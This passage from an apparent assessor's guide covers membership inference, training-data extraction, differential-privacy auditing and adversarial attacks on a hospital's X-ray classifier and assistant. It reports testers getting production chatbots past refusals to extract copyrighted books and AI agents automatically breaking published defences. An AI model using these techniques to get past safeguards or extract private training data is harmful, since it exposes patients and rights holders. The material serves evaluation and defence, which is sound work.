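Suppose the comparison models give an unusual tuberculosis scan an average score of about 4 if they trained on it and about 1 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The company's classifier scores it at 3.5. The likelihood ratio is $e^{3}$, or about 20, which is strong evidence that the scan was in the training data. For a clear, healthy scan, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, with the same standard deviation, and the classifier might score it at 6. The classifier is more confident about the healthy scan (99.8%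 against 97%), but the ratio is only 1.02, so the tester has learned almost nothing about whether that scan was in the training data.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everybody else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone.

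The same thing happens in real tests. This table gives some of Carlini and colleagues' results on two sets of small photographs and one set of Wikipedia text.

| Attack | Data | Average accuracy | True positives at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | CIFAR-10 photographs | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Loss alone | CIFAR-100 photographs | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-10 photographs | 63.8% | 8.4% |
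| LiRA | CIFAR-100 photographs | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| LiRA | WikiText-103 | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-100 the two attacks have similar accuracy, yet one confidently identifies more than a quarter of the training records and the other none. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

The danger to a patient also depends on how many of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a city are in it, and an attack performs as LiRA did on CIFAR-10. It would correctly flag 84 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000, so slightly more than half of the people it flags would not be in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision on models that generalise well fell from near-perfect to substantially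 lower levels when tests used realistic shares of members and thresholds taken from comparison models.

### Tests that detect a date instead

Training hundreds of comparison models is practical when each takes a few minutes, but not when each is a large language model. Many researchers therefore used existing models to test attacks that require less computation. They treated old Wikipedia articles as probable training data and articles written after the model's training ended as text it had not been trained on, then checked whether an attack could tell the two groups apart.

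Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed what was wrong with this by building a classifier that only counted words and never used the language model. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a widely used set of Wikipedia excerpts, the word counter scored 0.99, while a published attack that did use a language model had scored 0.74. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On a set of books, the word counter scored 0.94, partly because the newer books differed in small points of style, such as "didn't" versus "did not".

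So a high score on these datasets may show only that an attack can distinguish old text from new. When Meeus and colleagues ran several published attacks on randomly split training and test data, none did significantly better than chance.

The hospital could easily make the same mistake. If it bought a new scanner in 2025, a tester who compared training scans from 2023 with outside scans from 2026 could separate them perfectly by the differences between scanners, without learning anything about privacy.

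The remedy is to create random, unique marker records before training and flip a coin to decide whether to include each one. Any systematic difference between the model's responses to the included and excluded records must then come from training. The provider has to plan this in advance, since nobody can add markers to a finished model, and an artificial marker may be easier or harder to memorise than a real letter. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids markers by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. It compares the data used just before the save with the data used just after. Both sets come from the same source, but the saved copy was trained only on the earlier one. This works only if the provider kept such a copy and knows the order in which the data was used.

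Overlap between the training data and outside text is harder to remove. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that the two often share long phrases, which makes the distinction between them less clear. If a referral letter quotes a patient's message, and only the letter was in the training data, it is unclear whether the message counts as a member of that data.

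### What better tests find in language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models, with up to about a billion parameters, and used 128 comparison models for each attack. When a model had passed once through an amount of data suited to its size, the AUC was always below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeated training on the same data made the attack more accurate. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

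AUC is still an average, and these were small models trained for the experiment. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to real conditions. They repeated a late stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they randomly chose one to add to the training data. The institute had already released a model trained on otherwise identical data in the same order, which gave them a nearly ideal comparison model, better than any real attacker would have.

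Even with this advantage, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This rose to 8.8% when the test accounted for how noisy each document's score was. If 0.2% of the suspected documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of those the basic test flagged would be false alarms.

That is fairly reassuring for a patient whose data consists of one long letter. It is less so in other cases:

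- **Repetition.** The test caught 6% of scientific papers that the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times. These figures are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.
- **Short, formulaic text.** With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of papers. Patients' messages may be closer to the posts.
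- **Several documents together.** Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

The result for collections matters most to an assessor, because a patient with a dozen messages in the training data may be much easier to detect than a test on any one message would suggest. The test also needs similar messages from outside the training data and a comparison model similar to the one being tested, so thirteen messages won't always be enough.

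Banaei and colleagues also measured how much the comparison model matters. The AUC was 0.767 with the ideal comparison model and 0.745 with one trained on the same data in a different order. It fell to 0.603 with an earlier published version of the model, and was at most 0.566 without a comparison model. An assessor who has only the finished model could therefore find almost nothing even when an attacker with a close comparison model could find a good deal. Usually only the provider can supply such a model, so the assessor should ask for one before training starts.

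In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got a somewhat better result without comparison models, an AUC of 0.68 for the best of 18 attacks. They matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. Unlike Banaei and colleagues, they did not match on how hard the text was for the model to predict, so some of the 0.68 may reflect easy text rather than membership. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the gap between their best attack and guessing.

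Further training doesn't remove the traces. After Banaei and colleagues trained their raw language model to be an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Getting text out of a model

In the usual extraction experiment, which Google ran on VaultGemma, researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it produces the next 50.

In early experiments, attackers who could only query the models recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that later studies recovered more text when models were larger and when passages occurred more often in the training data.

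Several recent experiments use books, whose printed text anyone can compare with the model's output. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues used an open-weight Llama 3 70B model to reconstruct nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They recovered more from popular books, which probably occur many times in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models. Most of the models had memorised little of some books, but Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised more than half of several.

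Commercial systems add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each system the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

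| System | Share of the book recovered | Did the testers have to get past a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run with its own settings, so the table doesn't rank the systems, and it doesn't cover newer models. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. A model can refuse to reproduce text that it still holds, and this applies to the hospital too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the plain request but still held nearly the whole book.

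The book results probably overstate the risk to most text about patients, because a famous novel appears many times in training data and a patient's letter may appear only once. They are a better guide to the risk for details that recur, such as a phone number.

#### Memory or a good guess?

Personal data is harder to study than books. Diwan and colleagues, for instance, couldn't tell whether VaultGemma had memorised the real contact details it produced or guessed them.

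Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose distinguishing memorisation from ordinary prediction by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. But the same test would flag about 1.84% of the unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

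Length matters mainly because long passages are hard to predict. A model that completes "take one tablet twice a" with "day" has revealed nothing about its training data. A phone number is also short, but it is nearly impossible to guess, so a match can still be good evidence of memorization.

### What a model can be made to reveal, and what it reveals in ordinary use

A model may have memorised a passage and still be very unlikely to produce it. If the chance of producing it on one attempt is $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

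$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Cooper and colleagues applied this to *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. They judged, by comparison with a later book by the same author, that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% had at least a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest had probabilities near $10^{-21}$ per attempt. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take about seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing such a passage.

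This distinction matters for the EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous, which considers the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A passage that would take billions of years to extract should not count for much. But a limit on attempts makes sense only for attackers who have to wait for the model to write something. Somebody with a copy of the model can calculate the probability of any sentence directly. To learn a named patient's diagnosis, they could compare the probabilities of 200 candidate diagnoses without the model producing any of them. A limit of 100,000 attempts is therefore reasonable for an assistant that people can only query, but too lenient for a published model.

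Membership tests and extraction attacks can also identify different records as at risk, so an assessor needs to run both. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their membership test flagged most strongly, 713 of which were in the training data. They couldn't extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

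None of these experiments measures leaks in ordinary use, which also count under the EDPB's test. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which needed no jailbreak, were given the opening of a book and asked to reproduce the rest. Patients asking about their appointments do not make requests like that.

The hospital could estimate the ordinary rate during a trial by searching the assistant's replies for names, numbers and long phrases that occur in the training data but not in the writer's own record. If 10,000 replies contain none, the rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, provided that later use resembles the trial. At 1,000 replies a day, that limit still allows about two leaks a week. Leaks from the hospital's database, including those caused by prompt injection, need to be counted separately.

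### Using an attack to check a differential-privacy claim

Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus delta. Turning this round gives the smallest epsilon that fits an attack's results:

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{true-positive rate}-\delta}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

An attack with a 5% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate implies an epsilon of at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, if delta is negligible. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes this kind of privacy auditing as a test of whether an implementation meets its claimed specification.

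Suppose the company claims $\varepsilon=1$ for its classifier, but its code mistakenly clips the average gradient of each batch instead of each scan's own gradient. One unusual scan can then influence the model more than the proof allows. The classifier's accuracy looks normal, so it doesn't reveal the bug. An assessor makes a conspicuous marker scan, trains 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without it, and runs a membership test on all of them. The test flags 50 of the models trained with the marker and one trained without it.

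Those are the same rates as before, 5% and 0.1%, but one false positive is very little data. Allowing for chance, the true-positive rate could be as low as 3.7% and the false-positive rate as high as 0.56%. The formula then gives a lower limit of about 1.9, with 95% confidence. This refutes the claim of 1 but would not refute a claim of 2, although the uncorrected figure of 3.9 seemed to. With the same rates and 100,000 models of each kind, the lower limit would be about 3.7.

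An audit like this can refute a provider's claim but can't confirm it. As *UniAud* (2025) explains, the epsilon that a provider derives mathematically is an upper limit for the worst case. The attack gives a lower limit, and the real loss of privacy lies between the two. The number of models also limits what an audit can find. With 1,000 models of each kind, even a flawless attack could not establish an epsilon above about 5.6, so this audit could not refute a claim of $\varepsilon=8$, even if the claim were false.

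#### Auditing with one training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that uses many markers in a single training run instead of training many models. The tester prepares, say, 1,000 markers, flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, trains the model once, and then guesses which markers went in. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the procedure with a fixed number of "in" and "out" guesses, so the tester can guess only for the markers with the clearest scores.

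The coin makes the odds for each marker even at the start, and with delta at zero the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The chance of a correct guess is then at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is about 73% at $\varepsilon=1$. If the tester makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, the claim of $\varepsilon=1$ is in trouble, since luck would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 audits.

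A later paper, *Let's Ask Gauss*, gets tighter lower limits from the same single run. It presents evidence that the markers' scores follow a roughly normal distribution, and uses the scores themselves instead of reducing each one to a yes-or-no guess, which loses more information. The one-run approach is particularly useful in federated learning, where an assessor could hardly ask every participating hospital to repeat the training.

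The assessor has to arrange this with the provider beforehand. The markers should also be as conspicuous as the most unusual real records, because markers that blend in will make almost any training procedure look private.

### Defences that come without a proof

Many providers rely on defences with no mathematical guarantee, such as hiding the classifier's confidence or trying to reduce overfitting. The usual evidence for such a defence is that an attack works less well with it than without it.

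A defence can lower an attack's average success rate without protecting the most exposed people. Suppose 10,000 patients are in the training data, ten of whom have a very rare disease. Without the defence, the attack identifies all ten and 5% of the others. The defence reduces the 5% to 1%, but the attack still identifies all ten. The overall true-positive rate falls from 5.1% to 1.1%, which a provider could advertise as a reduction of almost 80%.

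The choice of attack can also make a defence look better than it is. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early membership attacks used one threshold for all records, and that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves them. A defence that stops only an early attack may do little against LiRA. A fair test requires an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

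*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, however, found that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from a model trained on other data, removed much of LiRA's apparent advantage without making the model less useful. It concludes that these measures can provide strong protection in practice. That may well be true for most patients, but a result about the whole dataset doesn't show whether the ten with the rare disease are protected.

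The same paper found that LiRA's scores still rank records usefully, even where they don't identify members reliably. An assessor could look for such patients by using the ranking to pick out the most exposed records, and report the results for them separately. The very top of the list varied from run to run, so the assessor should repeat the ranking with different comparison models before deciding whom to include.

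### Finding exposed patients before training

Before any model exists, an assessor can start checking a dataset for people whose data is exposed. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 measures of dataset quality, including anonymity and confidentiality. According to Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, the group behind the report also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on all 18.

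The anonymity measure groups people who share the same identifying facts, such as age and postcode. If the smallest group contains $k$ people, the risk of re-identification is

$$R=\frac{1}{k}$$

ETSI gives 0.05 as an example of an acceptable limit, which requires at least 20 people in every group. It tried the measure on a public dataset of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census. Grouping people by age, race, sex and country left at least one person alone in a group, so $k=1$ and the risk was 100%.

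The confidentiality measure is the share of sensitive records that have the required protection, such as masking or encryption. The census data scored 0% because all of it was in plain text.

The anonymity score is 100% whether one person is unique or 10,000 are, so an assessor should also ask how many people are in small groups. Even a large enough group isn't always safe. In one of ETSI's examples, two people share an age band and a postcode area, and ETSI puts the chance of learning their medical condition at 50%. But both have flu, so anyone who knows their age and postcode can be certain of the condition. The confidentiality score would be 100% for a hospital that encrypts every record, but a model trained on the decrypted records could still memorise them.

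The anonymity measure also suits tables better than scans or letters, nearly all of which are unique. ETSI's uniqueness measure, which counts identical records, may be more useful for scans and letters, since repetition made documents much easier to detect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. The uniqueness measure found 24 identical pairs in the census data, but it would miss a phone number repeated across different letters.

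The measures can help an assessor decide whose records to test, although they cannot show what a trained model will reveal. For example, if a few patients in the table that accompanies the X-rays are alone in their groups, their records are the ones to try first in a membership inference test.

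## Experiments with altered inputs, and what defences do to privacy

An assessor has to check both whether a classifier leaks its training data and how easily somebody can make it give wrong answers. The two checks are related because training a classifier to withstand altered inputs can make it leak more, and training it privately can make it easier to fool.

### How an attacker finds a harmful change

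Evasion is an optimisation problem. Training searches for parameters that make the error small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and searches for a change to the scan that makes the error large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $r$ is the most the attacker may brighten or darken any one pixel. Papers on evasion usually call this limit epsilon, but it is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy.

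An imaginary scan has four pixels. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts 2 to get a score $z$, and gives the probability of disease as $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 | | |
| Original scan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Altered scan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 45% |

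The patient has the disease, so the error grows as the score falls. The gradient of the error with respect to the pixels is $-0.31$ times the weights, or $(-0.93,\ 0.62,\ -1.24,\ 0.31)$. The attacker follows its signs, darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4. Changing each pixel by $r=0.1$ lowers the score by $0.1\times(3+2+4+1)=1$, and the classifier now rates the patient as probably healthy.

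A change of 0.1 might be visible, but a real scan has far more pixels. Suppose a scan has 224 by 224 pixels and the weights average 0.01 in size. Moving every pixel in the harmful direction by one of the 255 steps between black and white lowers the score by about 2, enough to cut a probability from 82% to 39%. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the score would typically move by less than 0.01. A classifier that copes well with random noise may therefore still be easy to fool.

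In a neural network, the gradient changes as the scan changes, so attackers take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and trim any change that goes over the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Attacks without access to the parameters

An attacker who can only send scans and read the answers can estimate the gradient by experiment. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the probability from 69.0% to 69.6%, so the pixel's weight must be positive. Testing every pixel of a full-size scan this way would take about 50,000 queries per step, so practical attacks usually change groups of pixels at random and keep the changes that help. The company can slow such attacks by limiting queries or hiding the probabilities.

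Neither measure stops *transfer*, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. RobustBench, a public table that ranks defences for image classifiers, includes one defence built on top of another model in the table. The defence classified 71.28% of images correctly under the standard attack, but 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on the underlying model. The hospital's classifier could have the same weakness if the company started from a model that anyone can download.

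### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le r}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

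Training with a single attack step instead of many is a shortcut that can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at a limit of 8/255, models trained this way classified 84.89% of ordinary images correctly but 0% of images altered by a strong attack. Testing them only on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

### The standard test and the best scores

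The strong attack in that experiment was AutoAttack, the standard test in this field. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four. Another model in the same experiment scored 51.31% under a single attack, PGD with 50 steps, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, and records a lower score if someone finds a better attack. The table below gives RobustBench's best results on two sets of small photographs, and one result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, who ran their own AutoAttack test. All the results use a limit of 8/255.

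| Photographs | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best in RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Best in RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Even the best models misclassify about a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 images and more than half of the CIFAR-100 ones. This is the simplest version of the problem, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a "toy" problem in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They say progress on it has still been slow, often because of weak testing.

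The best scores also take a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the top model in RobustBench's table used another 300 million synthetic ones. A company with a few hundred scans of a rare disease could hardly do the same.

#### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The first two rows of the table show robustness reducing ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point, which understates the loss because the ordinary model there is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with better reference points. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, so the top robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending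 on the test.

This could be a poor trade for the hospital. The protected classifier would make its extra mistakes on ordinary patients every day, while an attack with altered scans might never happen. The hospital should therefore ask how accurate the protected classifier and the best unprotected one each are.

### What the size limit leaves out

A limit of 8/255 describes an odd attacker, who can edit every pixel of a stored scan but only slightly. Such an attacker could often replace the file with another patient's scan instead. Small changes make more sense when the attacker also has to get the image past a radiologist.

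Like a certified radius, this limit does not cover physical changes. When a patient leans slightly to one side, some pixels at the edge of a rib might change by 0.4, about 13 times the limit. A high score at 8/255 does not show how a model handles such changes, or patches and rotations.

In *Auto-ART* (2026), the robust accuracy of ten models fell by an average of 23.5 percentage points when they had to withstand attacks under several kinds of size limit instead of one. The limits applied to digital changes to pixels, so the figure doesn't cover physical objects.

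### "It withstood our attacks, so it is robust"

If the company attacks its own classifier, fails to fool it, and concludes that it is robust, the history of this field gives assessors good reason to suspect that the attack was weak.

This would happen with the four-pixel classifier if the company added a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel would then usually make no difference, so the gradient would be zero, PGD would have no direction to follow, and the attack would fail on every scan. But the altered scan in the table contains only multiples of 0.1, so rounding doesn't change it and the new classifier still misclassifies it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient and find that scan in one step.

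The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking. The defence can make the gradient missing or wrong, as rounding does. It can add randomness, so the gradient differs each time. Or it can run the input through many rounds of calculation, which makes the gradient vanish or become enormous.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that were supposedly secure against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper presents an attack technique for each of the three types of obfuscated gradient.

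Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often didn't find the weaknesses either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single method would have worked on all thirteen. Developers may be bad at attacking their own work because they have spent months thinking about why it should hold and have little to gain from breaking it.

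Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so their result doesn't mean that every defence fails. Adversarial training has held up fairly well. A well-known classifier trained this way and published by Madry and colleagues scored 47% under PGD in a 2019 experiment, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for the entry from the same paper. Four other published defences in RobustBench's table score below 2%. Years of attacks by people who want to break a defence are much better evidence of its strength than a few weeks of tests by its developer.

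### How far AI can break defences by itself

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target. AI agents that write code have since automated some of that tuning.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it pushed a defence's accuracy below half its ordinary level. In the conference version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the published defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone broke 13% of the published defences, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. These models are well behind today's best, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

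The earlier version of the paper shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. It failed on the other 20 before it had properly started to attack them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written with an old version of one software library. Using an old library is not a security measure, so an AI agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is secure unless the assessor knows how far the agent got.

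A successful attack is easy to verify by running the altered images through the classifier. The agents cost between about $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so cost is little reason for an assessor not to try one. Researchers have also used agents to attack language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that such automated research should be the minimum test for a defence.

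### What an audit report has to say

A statement such as "the classifier is 73% robust" is therefore almost meaningless alone. To make it useful, the report needs to include:

- the size limit, how the testers measured it, and which real attacker it represents
- what the testers knew, including whether they had the parameters and the code of the defence
- the ordinary accuracy of the protected classifier and of a good unprotected one
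- each attack, with its number of steps, restarts and queries, and how the testers adapted it to the defence
- the share of scans that survived all the attacks together
- evidence that the attacks were working properly
- who ran the tests, how long they spent, and which version of the classifier they attacked.

The share of images that survived all the attacks matters because different attacks succeed on different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studied attacks that can change only a few pixels, such as 20 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, but can change them by any amount. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, a new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an existing one failed. The existing attack succeeded in 263 cases where the new one failed, which would have been missed if only the new attack's results had been reported.

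Testers can check for broken attacks in a few simple ways. An attack that can change the scan without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the scan with a different one. If an attack that can only query the model does better than one that uses the gradient, the gradient is probably misleading. Auto-ART's automatic check for gradient masking caught 11 of 12 known cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 64%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the five checks researchers commonly use even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

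The result is best reported as a minimum failure rate. If 270 of 1,000 scans fail, testers can report that an attacker within the stated limit can fool the classifier on at least 27% of such scans, with a sampling margin of about three percentage points either way. That margin doesn't cover untried attacks, which could only raise the rate.

### How adversarial training can expose patients

If the company follows all this advice and adopts adversarial training, it may make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against evasion and found that all six had this effect. These are their results for three of the defences on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would score 50% in the last column.

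| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.25% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 90.10% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based adversarial training | 87.99% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

The explanation is that adversarial training teaches the model to withstand changes to its training images, and this doesn't carry over fully to new ones. The PGD-trained model resisted attacks on 96.08% of its training images but only 46.61% of test images. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image and guessing that it was in the training data if the model still classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of training and test images, the guess is right

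$$\frac{0.9608+(1-0.4661)}{2}\approx 74.7\%$$

of the time. This simple rule gets within a percentage point of the 75.67% in the table, so the gap in robustness explains most of the leak.

How much a model leaks depends on more than its robustness. Difference-based training, which penalises the model for answering differently when an image changes, gave almost the same accuracy under attack as PGD training but leaked considerably less. Training methods designed to give provable robustness leaked too. On face photographs, the worst of the six defences raised the attacker's advantage over guessing to 4.5 times that for an ordinary model.

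These accuracies are averages, which can hide how exposed particular patients are. Song and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best for the attacker. The effect on a hospital's X-rays could therefore be quite different in size.

Altered inputs can also mislead a membership test. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) studies images altered so that the test wrongly reports them as training data. If somebody claims the company trained on their scan without permission, the assessor should get the scan from the hospital's archive, not from the claimant.

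### What private training does to robustness

Protecting privacy can also weaken a model's resistance to attack. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) compared differentially private and ordinary models under a broad range of evasion attacks. Their results suggest that private models are less robust, and that adversarial examples transfer better between private models than between a private and an ordinary one.

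One likely reason is that the noise added in private training can help an attacker greatly even when it hardly affects ordinary accuracy. Suppose the noise leaves random errors of about 0.01 in the weights of a simple classifier that takes 50,176 pixels as input, and each pixel is typically about 0.2 above or below average brightness. On an unaltered scan, the errors mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.45. But an attacker can choose the direction in which to change each pixel so that the effects of the errors add up. If each pixel can change by up to 8/255, the errors alone let the attacker move the score by about 12.6.

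*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a similar conclusion for small networks, where the adversarial error includes a noise term that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives another reason: clipping and noise slow training and make the boundaries between classes less smooth.

Boenisch and colleagues also found that some settings for private training cause gradient masking. The private model would then appear robust in an evasion test when it isn't. A misleading good score is worse for the hospital than a bad one, because nobody would know to look for the problem.

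#### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Private training probably doesn't make a model less robust to attack in every case. Zhang and Bu's *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) argues that private training can produce robust models. *DeMem* (2024) notes that many experiments have found a trade-off between privacy and robustness, though nobody has proved that it is inevitable. In its own experiments, adding even a little privacy noise to adversarial training greatly reduced both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. The outcome probably depends a good deal on the training method and its settings, so the hospital can't use either result to predict what will happen with its own classifier.

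A correct differential-privacy guarantee remains valid when the company also uses adversarial training, provided that the altered copies of a scan count as that patient's data. At $\varepsilon=2$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, membership inference can't have a true-positive rate above about 0.74%, however robust the model is. The leaks that Song and colleagues found came from models without such a guarantee. Combining the two methods therefore doesn't have to weaken privacy, but it may reduce accuracy and robustness.

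### When a privacy defence only hides the leak

Recent work has found a close link between robustness and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs something like the training images. Torp and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that models with three common privacy defences leaked less when they were easier to fool. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack together predicted the leakage almost perfectly. They attribute this to robust models relying on features that people can see, such as the shape of a face, which are the same features an attacker needs to reconstruct a recognisable image.

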